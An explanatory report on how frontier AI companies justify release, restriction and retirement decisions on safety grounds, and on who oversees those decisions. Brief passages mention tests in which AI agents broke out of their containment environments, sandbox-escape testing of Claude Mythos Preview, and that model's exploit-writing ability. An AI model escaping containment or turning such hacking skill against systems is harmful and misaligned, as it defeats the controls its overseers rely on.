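# How frontier AI companies justify product decisions on safety grounds, and who holds them to account

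## What does it mean to justify a product decision on safety grounds?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as well as Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Like any software company, they make product decisions, which cover whether to offer a model or feature, when, to whom and in what form, and when to change or withdraw it. AI companies are unusual in how often they say they made such a decision to prevent harm. This report calls that public claim a safety rationale. In an early and much-debated example from February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of a text generator called GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it.

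Safety comes up as a reason for at least seven kinds of product decision, though not always in the company's own account:

- Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the best-known later case.
- Restricting a model to selected customers or partners, known as a restricted release. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5 only to chosen partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.
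- Redirecting or weakening answers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, which are technical measures that block, redirect or weaken a model's answers to certain requests. Some safeguards pass the request to a different, usually less capable or more cautious model, called a fallback.
- Hiding part of the output. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in 2024, users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.
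- Delaying a launch. OpenAI put off its Astra model in the summer of 2026, a delay that Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), set beside a run of tests in which AI agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them.
- Loosening an earlier restriction, as OpenAI did in November 2019 when it finally released the full GPT-2.
- Retiring a product. In a post of January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, a model with a devoted following, from ChatGPT two weeks later. Here the company cited low usage, and the talk of safety came from unnamed sources.

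Nearly everything on that list can also benefit the company commercially. Retiring an old model frees the computers that ran it. Hiding the chain of thought makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. A model that only a few partners can use costs less to serve than one open to everybody.

### Where companies give their reasons

The longest account usually comes in a system card, the document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. It covers biological weapons, hacking, the model's ability to automate AI research, and benchmark scores, and it assesses at length whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Like every Anthropic system card, it also has a section on how the company reached its release decision. The table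 of contents has no heading for what the model costs to run or what Anthropic might earn by selling it.

A safety framework is a company's more general written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Several developers have published one voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking and autonomous behavior. They differ in ways that matter to anyone holding a company to its word: where the thresholds lie, how often the company tests, how much margin it leaves between a test result and a threshold, and whether its response to danger could include deleting the model or would go no further than pausing development. A framework also doesn't settle every case. Anthropic notes in the Mythos Preview card that its framework did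 not require it to withhold the model. A company can also rewrite its framework without announcing the change, as *Silent Revision* (2026) discusses.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments. OpenAI may redact or summarize this material where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety", so a reader who notices a gap may not be able to tell whether the reason was commercial or safety-related. The company also commits to keeping a fuller internal record of its safety advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information.

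Companies also give reasons in less formal places. They write launch posts to sell a product as well as to explain it. Executives post on social media, often with more candor and less detail. They also give interviews, such as the one OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to the business newsletter Stratechery about Astra and alignment. An interviewer can at least ask a follow-up question. When companies sell shares to the public, they make securities filings for investors, who can sue over a materially false statement.

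### The stated reason and the real one

A company's explanation matters because outsiders have little else to judge its decision by. The company holds the test results, the cost figures and the record of its internal debate. Withholding a model makes the problem worse because outsiders can't test it themselves. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the company's results without it.

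Safety and profit often favor the same decision, so showing that a company gained from a decision doesn't show that it was insincere about the danger. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three business incentives for safety research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Its example of the third is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. In a post on the lessons of its early deployments, OpenAI wrote that basic safety research has significant benefits for the commercial utility of its systems.

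There are four distinct cases, most clearly defined by what the company would have done if the facts had been different.

Safety alone drove a decision if the company would have made it without any commercial benefit but would not have made it without the danger. Motives were mixed if safety and commercial interest both contributed to the decision. Either motive might have been enough by itself, or both might have been necessary, and outsiders rarely learn which. A safety rationale is a pretext if commercial interest drove the decision and the company would have done the same without the danger. A company may also make a decision for safety reasons but give a different reason, which leaves the public with no safety rationale to examine.

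The retirement of GPT-4o may come close to that last case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1 percent of users still picked the model on a given day. OODA Loop, a news digest, carried a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI dropped the model partly because the company had struggled to contain the potential for harm. Low usage may also have been a reason. Silence about the harm would not be surprising, since a company that calls its own product dangerous gives an argument to anyone who wants to sue over it.

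These definitions assume a company has a single motive. A safety team may want a delay because of a test result while the finance department welcomes it for other reasons, and there may be no fact about which was the company's motive. A company can also be sincere but wrong, if it honestly fears something that turns out not to happen. Much of the argument over GPT-2 confused the question of whether OpenAI was sincere with the question of whether it was right.

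### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it often took a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In its launch post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It released only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

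The post caused a lot of controversy, but it was tentative. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field time to talk and to limit how many organizations could publish an equivalent at first.

Many machine-learning researchers saw the move as a bid for attention. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's handling of the press added to this impression. The company had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which The Next Web considered normal practice, but according to EFF, a digital rights group, a few of them got access to the full model when researchers could not. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Anima Anandkumar, a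 research director at Nvidia, objected that secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop a malicious actor from rebuilding the model. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, even though they did not think this particular model was especially risky.

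The critics were in effect alleging that the safety grounds were a pretext for seeking fame. The motive could hardly have been sales, because OpenAI did not begin opening its models to developers through its commercial API until June 2020.

OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. This method is now known as staged release, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses GPT-2 as its example.

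By November the company had found "minimal evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and it found no code or working tools. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the launch, so by OpenAI's own account, the publicity had prompted some of the interest in misuse that the company was monitoring.

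Other findings were less comforting. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI summarized with the final release of GPT-2, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI treated the small increase over the previous version as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone.

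The low count of misuse is limited evidence for either side. The monitoring all took place before the full model was public, so it cannot show that a full release in February would have been harmless. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, the case for waiting had weakened for reasons unrelated to misuse, because students had replicated the model and others had released larger ones.

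The argument resumed in 2025, this time over OpenAI's reasons for its treatment of GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described that treatment as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had since left the company, rejected this. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said none of the decision had rested on that belief. He also worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping until it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 launch post supports his claim about the decision, since it discusses misuse, replication and publication norms and does not mention a sudden jump.

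The public record doesn't show that the decision was a publicity stunt. In February, OpenAI promised to revisit it in six months, and the company did so, published its analysis and released the model. OpenAI also got a great deal of attention, which it could have welcomed even if its fear was sincere.

### GPT-4 and the undisclosed details of 2023

By March 2023, OpenAI had paying customers, rivals trying to catch up, and billions in investment, mostly from Microsoft. It released GPT-4 to subscribers and businesses, but this time withheld details of how it had built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the training data and the training method. OpenAI explained the omission in half a sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said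 it planned to show more to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two considerations against the scientific value of openness, but did not say how it had weighed them itself.

Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did so within a day or so. He told Fortune that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*). In an interview with The Verge, he said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He also said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*).

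OpenAI had mixed motives, and Sutskever, a senior insider, ranked them. By his account, the company would probably have kept the same details secret even if GPT-4 had posed no danger, which makes the safety half of the rationale close to a pretext. But OpenAI had openly named competition, and named it first, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding its commercial motive. The report did obscure how much each reason mattered, and someone who read only that half-sentence could easily have thought they mattered equally.

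OpenAI may have had a third reason. Some observers suspected that it was silent about its training data because the data included copyrighted work. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the company could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. This leaves open whether OpenAI had given all its reasons, though it proves nothing about the data.

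Critics also made a safety case for disclosure. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that people who don't know what went into a model can't judge where it will fail, much as he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models had merit, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but objected to an individual company making the decision.

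## Who inside the company decides, and who can overrule them?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision to release a model, with advice from safety staff. Directors can step in, more easily at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic also has a trust, and OpenAI a nonprofit foundation, whose job is to put the public's interest ahead of profit. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body.

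### From test results to launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is that company's safety framework. The version that took effect in July 2026 was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026). Its central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each one goes through four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
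2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The CEO, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

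The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve the report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic assesses new models that arrive between Risk Reports, as they often do. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behavior, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Staff tested several snapshots of the model, and outside groups, including government organizations, ran their own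 tests. Experts wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determined how the model changed the analysis in the previous Risk Report. Anthropic published the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

Anthropic used that procedure to judge that catastrophic risks remained low, but not to decide to withhold the model, which it did because of the model's hacking skills. The card's overview of the release decision attributes that choice only to "we", so readers can learn who had the final say on the risk assessment but not on withholding the model.

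The officer also received weaker evidence than the orderly procedure suggests. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of the objectively scored tests, so those tests could no longer measure how dangerous it was. Anthropic relied instead on performance trends and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective". It also admits to finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

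The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates advice from decision more sharply. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and write up the results, along with the case that the planned safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, reviews these and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can look into the process and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's officer therefore shares in the decision, while OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, but OpenAI's directors have a clearer way to stop a launch.

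### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

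Delaware law, which governs both companies, does not set how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. It protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance. They must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A user harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground, and neither can a concerned employee who owns too little stock. Each company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it. Anthropic chose to publish a report on its progress in 2026, with a closing commentary from the trust, and promised one every year (Anthropic, 2026).

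In practice, the status mostly gives directors discretion rather than obligations. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's board could fire the CEO and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose a great deal. The board would only have to show that it had used a reasonable process to weigh shareholders' interests against the public's. By the same reasoning, a board could successfully defend its approval of a risky but profitable launch.

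A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, started as one in Nevada but had dropped the designation by May 2024, CNBC reported more than a year later.

### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. When it proposed to free that arm from the nonprofit's oversight, the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI changed its plan, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose the new version in return for a set of undertakings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*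 (2025) list them. The ones that bear most on product decisions are these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all, which replaces the usual balancing.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
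- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board. He may attend all its meetings, and he receives the information that it regularly gets.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

On paper, no other frontier AI company has promised as much. The state can take disputes over the California agreement to a court in San Francisco. But the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issue", so the mission-only rule may never apply if executives treat a launch date as a commercial question. The foundation also keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them.

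Critics focused on who sat on the boards. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, welcomed the mission-only rule and the committee's powers. But in comments reported in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he pointed out that the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. If the foundation's directors had dismissed the corporation's board, they would mostly have been dismissing themselves. Delaware's terms required a second foundation-only director within a year, which helps a little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the campaign Hedley worked with, was less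 harsh, calling the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

In late 2025, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release. He declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power or, if it hasn't, whether it saw no need to stop a launch or was afraid to.

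### Anthropic's trust, founders and scaling officer

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share in Anthropic, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no right to profits, and the trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's filing describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

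The trust doesn't approve ordinary releases. A change in April 2026 entitles it to regular briefings and lets it request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). If the trustees objected to what they learned, their main recourse would be to replace directors, who could then replace the CEO. That might work against a pattern of bad decisions, but it is a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week.

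Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the rest of the power. A company they jointly own holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and that the share disappears once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Employees get a class of shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust.

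Anthropic last changed its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder from the same group. Under the policy, the officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy when it is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price of the company's November stock offering, though each has pledged to give away 80 percent. A co-founder with that much at stake is not independent of the company in the way that an outside auditor is independent of a bank. That doesn't mean Kaplan judges risks badly, and few people know the models better.

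Anthropic has some protections against a weak or conflicted officer. Staff can report a breach to someone else, including an executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a summary of complaints every quarter. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. The February 2026 policy gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. The February policy also called for "separate internal reviewers", while the July version calls only for internal feedback. Not all the revisions weakened oversight, since the trust gained powers over the same months.

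### Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

The other three companies are ordinary corporations with internal review. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, the plan for dealing with a model that has reached a warning threshold goes to one or more internal councils. One of these, the AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, handles the most extreme risks. Meta's framework, from the same month, gives "senior-level decision-makers" the final say on a model's level of risk. xAI's framework, published in August 2025, assigns each kind of risk to an employee.

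All of these reviewers work for the company whose launch they review. They ultimately answer to owners whom other shareholders can't outvote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent at Meta. Musk kept control of SpaceX when it went public in June 2026 in an offering that raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

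DeepMind's leaders sought a stronger check after Google bought the company in 2014. They spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep powerful AI out of a single corporation's control, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. A council that management can dissolve can still do good work, and a controlling owner who takes a danger seriously can hold back a model without asking anyone. But if the owner disagrees, nobody else has the right to insist on holding it back.

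### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its oversight power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as CEO, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, gave details the following May on The TED AI Show, a podcast. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it nearly impossible to know how well those processes worked.

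Keach Hagey described two incidents involving OpenAI in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

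Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who joined after the crisis, replied to her in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the startup fund. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the firm's findings, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary also stated that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

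Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced more evidence from insiders. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, who had also voted to remove Altman, testified in a deposition about a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. But he also said that much of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, that he had not checked all of it with the people involved, and that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. His testimony makes it harder to dismiss Toner's account as one director's grudge, but it also supports the complaint that the board acted without a proper inquiry.

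The accounts from WilmerHale and Toner can both be true. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the directors were not reacting to a dangerous product. Toner's complaint is that the directors could not have recognized one, because they depended on the CEO for their information.

The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman and did so. Then nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, left the board. The 2025 undertakings address part of this problem by giving Kolter a right to the corporation's board papers, which should make it harder to withhold from the safety committee something the other directors know. That right won't help much if management tells neither the committee nor the other directors,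 which Toner says happened in 2022.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's test came when it changed its own rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, recounts that in the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That promise remained in the policy through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

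Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, the day the company also began using Mythos Preview internally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy dropped the earlier promise and put the strictest standards in the second group, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model able to double the pace of AI progress make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, more testing and published reports, but says it can't guarantee how safe such a model would be.

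In the policy, Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

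Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

The critics are right that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected stopping to do so. But the argument about rivals may also be correct, and being convenient doesn't make it a pretext. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building models that can greatly speed up AI research, the policy still commits it to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong protections, it must match them or wait. Anthropic itself judges whether either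 condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

The change also shows how little power the trust had over the policy. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees could not veto the change.

### Profit pressure and the reply to it

The general argument against relying on internal structures is that nearly everyone inside them gains when the company grows. Staff own shares, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of theirs in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. That deal was in doubt while Altman was gone. Executives need enormous sums for computers, and investors expect a return. Anthropic's stock offering raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported. A director who wants to stop a profitable launch may therefore have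 to oppose the CEO, the staff and the funders together, as OpenAI's board did. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that delays can lose customers to rivals who soon release the same dangerous capability. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's filing was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", as one might expect in a document written for investors.

The founders' votes at Anthropic and the foundation's shares at OpenAI, however, exist so that investors can't force a launch, and the law on public benefit corporations protects directors who turn down money. A company with a reputation for safety also has commercial reasons to protect it. Companies do sometimes make costly decisions. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that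 safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The February policy did not prevent this, and an April revision had made explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model two months before Anthropic's pause.

These decisions are evidence that executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence about oversight, because there is no public account in either case of a board, trust or committee overruling a CEO who wanted to go ahead. The votes that protect Anthropic's founders from impatient investors would also protect them from investors who thought a launch was reckless.

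## Why was Claude Mythos Preview held back from the public?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected organizations access for cybersecurity work only, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic cited the model's skill at hacking. Skeptics suggested that the company lacked the computers to serve everyone, wanted to keep rivals from copying the model, was courting large customers, or was after publicity. We have more evidence for judging these explanations than in most such cases, including a leaked draft, independent tests and the public release of a closely related model two months later.

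### What Anthropic announced

According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, or security flaws, within a few weeks. They included some in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

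- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, sat in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, could together give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The model worked out the combination itself.

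*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, gives technical details of some of the fixed flaws. Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe most of the others, since attackers could use the details of an unfixed flaw. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the hidden details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. Until then, outsiders can check only a handful of the thousands of flaws Anthropic says it found.

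In the system card, Anthropic also reported how well the model wrote exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. In one test, it gave the model 50 kinds of crash that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview did far better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic then repeated the test without those bugs. Across both tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. The tests left out some of Firefox's usual defenses, so a successful exploit would not by itself have let an attacker take over an ordinary user's computer.

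Outside testers, whom the card does not name, had the model attack a simulated corporate network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first model to finish the task. But it failed at a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs.

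Project Glasswing had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: the major cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), five times the price of Opus 4.6.

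In the announcement, Anthropic also said that before it could release a model this capable to the public, it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Because the company stated the condition in advance, nobody can say that it invented the condition later to explain a release.

### Danger from hacking ability

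The safety argument for a restricted release is mostly that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Once someone finds a flaw, the maintainers have to write a patch and users have to install it. If attackers get the same tool on the same day as defenders, they can exploit flaws before that happens. Flaws also remain dangerous for a while after they are published. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

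Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reported Amodei's May 5 statement that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that only a small fraction had been fixed. Amodei guessed that other labs were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models perhaps six to 12 months behind, and that defenders had about that long to fix the rest.

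In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits "one of our primary motivations" for restricting it. The model could turn a software flaw into a building block for an attack, then combine several blocks into a complete attack.

Independent tests partly support that concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

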